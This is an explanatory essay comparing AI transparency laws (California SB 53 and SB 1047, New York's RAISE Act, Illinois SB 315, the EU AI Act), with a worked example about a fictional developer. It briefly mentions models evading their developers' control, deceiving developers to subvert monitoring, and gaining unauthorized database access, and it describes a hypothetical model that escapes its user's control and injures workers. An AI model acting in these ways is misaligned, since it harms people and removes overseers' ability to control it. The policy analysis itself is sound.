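# Public transparency obligations on AI developers as a regulatory instrument

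## How a duty to disclose differs from an order to act

A public transparency obligation is a legal duty on a company to publish facts about its products and practices. The US Congress imposed an early one in 1906, when it required accurate labels on food, and after the stock market crash of 1929 it required companies that sold shares to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities (Fung, Weil and colleagues, *The Political Economy of Transparency*, 2004). In the 2020s legislators imposed similar duties on AI developers, especially developers of frontier models, which are very capable general-purpose models that laws usually define by the amount of computation used to train them. In September 2025 California passed the first US state law aimed at the safety of frontier models, which works mainly by requiring developers to publish information.

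People who agree that such models could do great harm disagree about what states should require of AI developers. Some would start by requiring them to publish information. Others want a public authority to decide which models a company may release, and others think states should place no special duties on developers.

### Who decides what is safe

A disclosure duty legally requires a company to publish or report specified information. The company breaks the law if it withholds the information, but it remains free to choose the conduct it reports on. A directive is a legal rule that requires or forbids conduct, such as a rule that a developer must pass a certain test before release or keep the means to switch a model off. Licensing is a directive that requires a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model.

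In practice, a disclosure duty leaves the developer to judge whether its model is safe, so it may publish a report that alarms experts and still release the model immediately. A directive gives that judgement to a public authority, whether that is a legislature writing the standard, an agency applying it, or a court deciding afterwards if the developer met it. Fung and colleagues describe a standard as an unambiguous signal that a firm has to comply with, and a disclosure rule as an ambiguous one, because it leaves the firm to decide whether, when and how to change anything.

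### From publication to changed conduct

A disclosure duty does not order a company to change its behavior, so any change has to come through the people who use the information. Fung and colleagues describe this process as an "action cycle" with six parts: the legal duty, the new information, the users' perception of it, the users' action, the company's perception of that action, and the company's response. For example, since 1997 Los Angeles County has required each restaurant to display a grade of A, B or C in its window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Researchers found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

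For an AI developer, the document is a safety plan or test report, and its possible readers are more varied. Customers can choose another company's model, investors can sell their shares, and insurers can charge more for cover or refuse it. Journalists can compare the report with the model's behaviour in use, courts can hold the developer to what it wrote, and legislators can study several companies' reports before writing a stricter law.

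A duty to disclose can fail at any step. The law may demand the wrong document. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined AB 2013, a 2024 Californian law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book learns almost nothing from a "yes"; she would need a way to look up the book. The document may also be untrue. When the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later abandoned this kind of check.

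Even an accurate, well-chosen document helps only if its readers can act on it. According to Fung and colleagues, most patients ignored hospital report cards and kept relying on their doctors, families and friends. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little effect, partly because workers could seldom choose another job. AI customers may have as little choice. Shen and colleagues point out that if all the leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, a customer who dislikes the practice has no alternative. Companies may also respond to a disclosure requirement in ways that nobody wanted. After US producers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them began to list it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

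Companies sometimes change their behavior before the public has seen any disclosures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. In both cases, managers acted on their guesses about how the public would react.

Anticipation of this kind may matter more for AI than the full cycle does, because restaurants are a favourable case for disclosure. The diner who sees a C in the window is the person who would fall ill, and can usually choose another restaurant nearby. A software firm that buys a very capable model benefits from its capability, while a cyberattack harms someone else, perhaps a hospital that never dealt with the developer. Customers therefore put little pressure on developers over the risks that frontier AI laws address, and more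 depends on insurers, courts and legislators. Research on environmental reporting offers some support for this view. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, found that persuasion and economic pressure did not drive changes in behaviour, and that reporting rules backed by a legal mechanism showed the most promise.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) argue in *Targeting Transparency* that a ban suits better than disclosure when companies' varied responses would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food. They also advise governments to look for other tools where no agreed measure of a risk exists. The possible harm from frontier AI is large enough to suggest a ban, but an agency without an agreed measure of the risk will struggle to define what it is banning.

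### Rules that hold a firm to its own plan

Management-based regulation lies between a duty to disclose and an order to act. The law requires a firm to write its own plan for reaching a public goal and, in the stronger versions, to follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the source of the term, sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A technology-based rule specifies equipment or steps. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as a maximum level of exposure to a chemical. A management-based rule applies earlier, while the firm is still planning.

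Since 1996, the US Department of Agriculture has required each meat processing plant to identify what could contaminate its food at every stage, find the points where it can control the danger, set a limit for each point, and monitor and correct its own work. The regulations do not prescribe the limits. Inspectors may read a plant's plan and records and take samples, but the plant does not need approval in advance.

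Coglianese and Lazer expect this form of regulation to work best where regulators cannot easily measure the harm and where firms differ widely or change their technology quickly. Both conditions seem to hold for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend it for AI, arguing that fixed barriers are unrealistic for the technology. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that developers should be responsible for devising safety practices, under close oversight, because they know more than regulators.

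A firm that knows how to be safe may still have no reason to act safely. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm learns its net payoff from carrying out a plan only after it has planned. If the payoff it expects exceeds the cost of planning and the actual payoff turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law. If planning looks too expensive but the actual payoff would be positive, government need only penalise a failure to plan. The hope behind a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is that firms made to plan will find their plans worth carrying out. The law requires firms to write plans for using fewer of these chemicals but not to follow them, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

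The hard case is a negative M, where the firm shelves its plan unless the expected penalty for doing so, P, is larger than the loss from carrying it out (M > −P). Coglianese and Lazer think the most likely situation is that firms lack the incentive both to plan and to act. A frontier developer has a large negative M if its own plan tells it to hold back a finished model while its rivals prepare to release theirs. A duty to write and publish the plan will not change its behavior much unless the law also enforces the plan. But a firm that expects to be bound by its plan has reason to write an undemanding one, or to hide what it found in its analysis.

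Disclosure rules and management rules overlap. Coglianese and Lazer class a disclosure rule as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers attend to the harm they cause, because gathering information is the first step in any planning. California's 2025 law goes further by requiring a large developer, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how.

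### Publication and confidential reports

A disclosure duty can also require companies to report only to the regulator. This was normal in the United States for much of the twentieth century. Companies sent their information on what Fung and colleagues call a "one-way trip" to Washington or a state capital, where officials used it to write standards and left most of it in the files. A confidential report can contain more than a public one, including trade secrets and test details that would help an attacker. But customers, investors and journalists cannot react to a report they never see, so the result depends on whether the agency notices the problem and has the power to do anything about it. Massachusetts treats its firms' toxics plans as proprietary, and so gives up any pressure that neighbours might have applied if they had seen the plans.

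The Californian law combines disclosure to the public with disclosure to the government. Developers must publish their frameworks and test summaries on their websites. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment, meaning their use of a model inside the company. A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise suggests some combination of general public statements, redacted reports and secure audits.

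### One dangerous model under both instruments

Suppose that a developer tests a new model and finds that it can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

Under a disclosure duty like California's, the developer has already published a framework with a threshold for this ability, and the model has crossed it. The developer adds safeguards, perhaps a filter that blocks requests for attacks, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model. By the day of release, it must publish a summary of its assessment, the result, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Anyone who thinks the decision reckless can then say so, cancel a contract or call for a new law. But the statute allows the developer to publish the summary at the same time as it releases the model, so outsiders may be unable to object until the model is already in use. Before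 then, they can influence the decision only if the developer fears their reaction.

The duty to comply with the framework adds a stricter limit. If the framework rules out releasing any model above the threshold without a particular safeguard, a release without that safeguard breaks the law. However, the developer chooses how strict the framework is and may later change it, even to loosen the limit, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

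Under a directive, the developer gives the model to an evaluator and may not release it until the evaluator is satisfied. If the evaluator is a government agency, this is licensing. The agency runs its own attacks on the model, asks for stronger safeguards and tests again. A competent agency can prevent harm, while a duty to disclose can only expose the decision that led to it. But the agency needs a workable standard of "safe enough" and people able to apply it. It can err by approving a dangerous model, or by blocking one that defenders would have used to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Developers can make both errors too, but they earn money when they release a dangerous model.

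### Two bills by one senator

California tried the two approaches in successive years, and the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was mostly a set of directives. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make a full shutdown possible, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have forbidden release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and let the state's Attorney General sue for penalties and damages.

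Under SB 1047, the developer in the cyberattack example would have decided for itself, before release, whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. It would not have needed a license, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to overrule its decision. Developers would also have had to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports. The bill's successor, SB 53, kept the publication requirement and dropped most of the others, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* details.

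| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes its assessment and must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Compulsory before training | Not compulsory |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not compulsory |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
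| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and the computation used to train them, regardless of their actual risk. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face stringent standards even for basic functions. He also wanted any such law to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom still supported requirements beyond publication. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. Wiener called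 the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Other critics had objected to the directives themselves. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) lists three of their targets: new legal liability for developers, a duty on cloud companies to monitor customers who might be training large models, and the shutdown rule, which worried people who publish models for anyone to download. Phillips-Robins and Singer see the shift to transparency in several states' bills as partly a response to that dispute.

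After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025 in favour of transparency among other measures. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the new bill prescribed no particular standard for developers' safety plans. The committee also proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to be able to, which shows how an order can become a disclosure. The enacted section on frameworks and reports does not include even this disclosure requirement.

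The veto message only partly explains this change. SB 53 still selects models by computation, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's most prominent objection also applies to the law he signed. But if the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer now has to write an unnecessary report, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit and a shutdown system. Newsom's demand for evidence explains more of it. A legislature that does not yet know which safety measures work has little basis for ordering any of them, but it can order companies to disclose which ones they use and what their tests find. The new bill was also easier to accept because the leading companies had already promised to do much of what it required. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as putting those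 voluntary commitments into law.

The California Legislature thought safety would require more than publication. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it stated its intent to create more transparency and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a legal duty and allowed the Attorney General to sue over a breach.

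## What the disclosure laws in force require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and finds transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at the centre of each. But much of the information these laws require goes only to officials, and some of their clauses require action other than disclosure.

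### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations along with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing the work into stages. A company that lightly adapts somebody else's large model appears to fall outside the law, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computation. A developer that has begun training and intends to use that much is already covered, so its duties can start months before the model is finished.

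The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts small companies, but also a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold little. Such a laboratory must still publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework, and it does not face the law's fines, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

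Both thresholds may soon be out of date. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the definitions. Scott Singer and colleagues say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. Their report on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (GovAI, 2026), was first published by the Carnegie Endowment.

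### What SB 53 makes public

The main public document is the frontier AI framework. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them
- applying safeguards when a model crosses a threshold
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
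- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The framework has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines by both size and cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or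 by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however large the damage. It also excludes risks from information that the public could get in similar form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

California prescribes only the topics the framework must cover, so a developer that wrote that it did not use outside evaluators would arguably have described how it approaches their use. Singer and colleagues say California has also yet to settle how much detail a framework needs.

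The second public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the day they release a model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page, but large developers must also add summaries of their risk assessments, which are the useful part. A developer may put all of this information in a system card, as the leading companies did before the law.

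The law requires a developer to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework. It does not list tests that every developer must run, or require the full results. Two companies with similar models can therefore both comply with the law while producing reports that a reader cannot compare.

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. The duty starts when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly development or evaluation. A developer could therefore use its strongest model for a year to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about that model.

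SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim may still break the law.

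The permitted redactions weaken these public duties somewhat. A developer decides what to redact, within the grounds the law allows, and no clause requires it to send the full text to the state.

### What SB 53 sends only to officials

Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The public can still read each developer's general description of how it manages internal use.

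Reports of accidents are confidential too. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
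- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur without injury or damage. Under the first heading, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft injures someone. Singer and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such an intrusion would count only if it led to one of the listed harms or the model had also deceived its developer in the way described. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

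The report can be short, covering the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review every report from a developer, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and Governor a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes the names.

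### The orders inside SB 53

The law's main directive is that developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework, even if it has published every required document on time. But the developer chooses the framework's wording, and it would be very hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

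The whistleblower rules are also directives, because they control how a developer treats its staff. They protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The rules protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist.

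Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. These rules may be as valuable to officials as the publication duties, because a safety researcher can tell them what the company left out of its published report.

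Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which bring the act close to California's law, on 27 March 2026.

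The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, replaces the original text entirely. Its definitions of frontier models, large developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents match California's, as do most of its publication duties. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten matters, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them, and this difference in wording may matter in court.

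New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, whichever comes first. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The larger difference is that New York creates a regulator with power to write rules, an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers provide more information after an incident or deliver their frameworks directly. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own. New York can therefore expand what developers disclose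 without returning to the legislature, although its law does not mention any power to set safety standards for models.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, giving their owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The requirement works more like a company register than a licensing system, because the law lists no safety grounds on which the office could reject a statement.

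The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no audit duty and no whistleblower section of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audit clause was removed after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

### Illinois adds an auditor

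Illinois restored the audit in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Otherwise, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines whistleblower protections like California's with New York's disclosure statement, 72-hour deadline and scale of fines. Developers must send incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

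A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including the full text of redacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read those documents on the premises without taking notes.

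The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication duties, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these requirements as a move from transparency to verification.

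Because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, the auditor has to compare what the company did with what it promised, using evidence that outside readers of a system card do not have. This comparison does not establish that a model is safe, since a developer can get a clean report by respecting a lenient threshold in its framework. The auditor also cannot delay a release.

Illinois made two smaller changes that may prove useful. Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so researchers can collect and compare them by computer. The state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee, not only safety staff, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure.

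Illinois requires transparency reports and incident reports starting in 2027, but it doesn't require developers to have a framework until 2028, even though the transparency reports include summaries of assessments made under that framework. For the first year, Illinois will in practice depend on the frameworks that California already requires.

All three states allow for a future federal standard. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois lets a designated federal standard replace its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Other states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

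### The European Union's confidential files

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to document far more than they publish. Article 53 places four duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Only the fourth duty requires them to publish anything, namely a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

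The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that EU authorities can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities. The Act has no revenue test, so a young company with a very large model must meet all the duties.

Article 55 mostly imposes direct requirements on providers of these models. A provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay. On cybersecurity, California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its practices and follow that description, whereas Article 55 requires protection that is adequate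 by a standard the developer does not choose.

Independent experts gave the European Commission a code of practice in July 2025 that fills in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may show that they comply by signing it or by other means. Signatories with systemic-risk models send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They publish summaries of these documents only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, as Alan Chan notes in a policy brief for GovAI. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm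 to health or property.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the "digital omnibus", mainly to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement.

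The Commission can act against a model that is not safe enough, even if the developer has described it accurately. No official can do this under SB 53. The Commission's power is not a licensing power, because a developer does not need its permission to release a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
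| Heavier duties apply to | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Over 10^25 operations, or by designation |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Under the code, to the AI Office; public summary only if needed |
| Risks of internal use | Summaries to the state | Summaries to the state | Summaries to the state | Within the provider's general duty to assess systemic risk |
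| Incident reports (confidential) | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No; the Commission can evaluate models |
| Power to add disclosure duties by rule | No | Yes | No | Limited; the Commission can update the documentation requirements |
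| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Two public accounts of training data

The EU's training summary follows a template from the AI Office. A provider names the large public datasets it used, describes other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and lists the internet domains from which it collected the most text and images. The provider does not have to list every work, so the novelist in the earlier example could not find out for certain whether a developer used her book.

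California's AB 2013 requires similar disclosures from many more companies, since it has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers had to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before they make a new or substantially modified system available to Californians. Besides copyright, the documentation covers the sources of the data, whether it includes personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law has been challenged in court.

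### One developer, from training to an accident

Suppose Calder, a fictional company in San Francisco, had revenues of $2 billion in 2027. On 1 February 2028 it starts training its first frontier model, which will take 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to sell the model across the United States and in Europe, and has signed the EU's code of practice. The laws are the same as they were in December 2026.

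Calder becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of training, because it has begun the run and intends to pass the threshold. SB 53 has no grace period, so Calder's framework should be on its website that day. The same document can serve New York and Illinois if it is detailed enough. Calder knows in advance that the run will pass the EU's threshold when it is 5% complete. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 15 February. Under the code, it then has four weeks, until 14 March, to finalise its framework for the AI Office. The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 May, 90 days after Calder first qualified. If the auditor delivers a report on 1 August, Calder must publish a summary and a redacted copy by 31 August.

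In June, Calder's engineers start using an early version of the model to write software. The company assesses whether the model could get around its monitoring and sends summaries to California every three months, so the first is due by about September. New York and Illinois receive similar summaries once their laws apply to the model, but nobody outside the company and the state offices that receive the summaries learns the results.

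Calder releases the model on 1 September 2028. By then it must have:

- published a transparency report with its risk summaries, in a machine-readable format for Illinois
- posted its training-data documentation for California and its training summary for the EU
- filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, which it would have needed earlier if it had developed any part of the model there
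- prepared its technical documentation for EU authorities and the information its European business customers need
- sent the AI Office its report on the model

Calder does not need any government's approval to release the model. But if Calder promised a safeguard in its framework that the model lacks, the release breaks the law in all three states.

At nine in the morning on 10 October, Calder learns that the model evaded its user's control while running machinery in a Rotterdam warehouse and seriously injured two workers. Because the loss of control caused bodily injury, it is a critical safety incident under the American definitions, which do not depend on where the injury happens. If the model is still running and could hurt someone else, Calder has until nine the next morning to alert an authority with jurisdiction. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by nine on 13 October.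 Its reports to California and, under the code, to the AI Office are due by 25 October. If a worker had died, the code's deadline would have been 20 October.

Calder does not have to publish any of these reports. The three states' next yearly accounts are due on 1 January 2029. If officials have reviewed the accident by then, the accounts will include it, but only in anonymous, combined figures. The public may hear of the accident sooner from the workers, the warehouse or the press. It may also notice a change in Calder's framework, because if the company materially tightens its rules on 1 November, it must publish the new version, with its reasons, by 1 December.

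If Calder had instead told nobody, each state could have sought up to $1 million for a first failure to report, for a total of up to $3 million. The EU could have fined it up to 3% of its turnover, about $60 million.

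## The case for starting with disclosure

SB 53 leaves most safety decisions to developers, which its supporters accept for now. They argue that no legislature yet knows enough to make those decisions well, so developers should have to publish what they know before officials write stricter rules. People with very different politics hold this view. The AI developer Anthropic proposed a disclosure law in July 2025, before California passed its own. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 on free-market grounds, as a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047.

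### Evidence for later rules

The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after his veto made the argument at length in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They began with an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may order precautions that prove useless. If it waits for better evidence, AI's abilities may jump before the government is ready, and it may be too late to prevent harm. In 2025, researchers had firm evidence that people used AI for scams and that models gave biased and unreliable answers. Their evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control was growing but inconclusive. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought they could harm whole societies within months.

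Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating" policy, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of accidents. Frontier developers know the most about their models' abilities and risks. Officials could use that information to decide which AI systems to buy, to judge whether developers' precautions are enough, and to aim a small enforcement staff at the right companies. But developers have kept much of it to themselves. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for steps to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

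Suppose a legislature wants developers to block requests for help with biological weapons. It would need to know which filters developers already use, how often attackers get past them, and how often the filters block legitimate biologists. Without this information, it may require a filter that works poorly.

The California report's main historical example is tobacco. In 1954, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the dangers of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed those dangers. The US Surgeon General did not formally link smoking to lung cancer until 1964. Oil companies did something similar. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to show how badly governments and the public can judge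 a risk when a company keeps the best evidence private. They do not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

The history of tobacco regulation also complicates the case for starting with disclosure. The first US regulation of tobacco, in 1966, was a disclosure rule that required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line over a stronger warning, and the weak federal rule displaced stronger efforts by the states, which made further regulation harder.

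Car safety is a more encouraging precedent. In 2000, Congress required disclosure of vehicles' rollover risk. According to Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey of the economics of disclosure, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, the requirement helped bring about minimum performance standards for rollovers in 2005.

Five years is a long time in AI, however. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues concede that society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules on AI. Their examples of successful regulation (seat belts, building codes and pesticide controls) all rely on directives. These examples support gathering evidence to write good directives, but give little support to relying on publication indefinitely.

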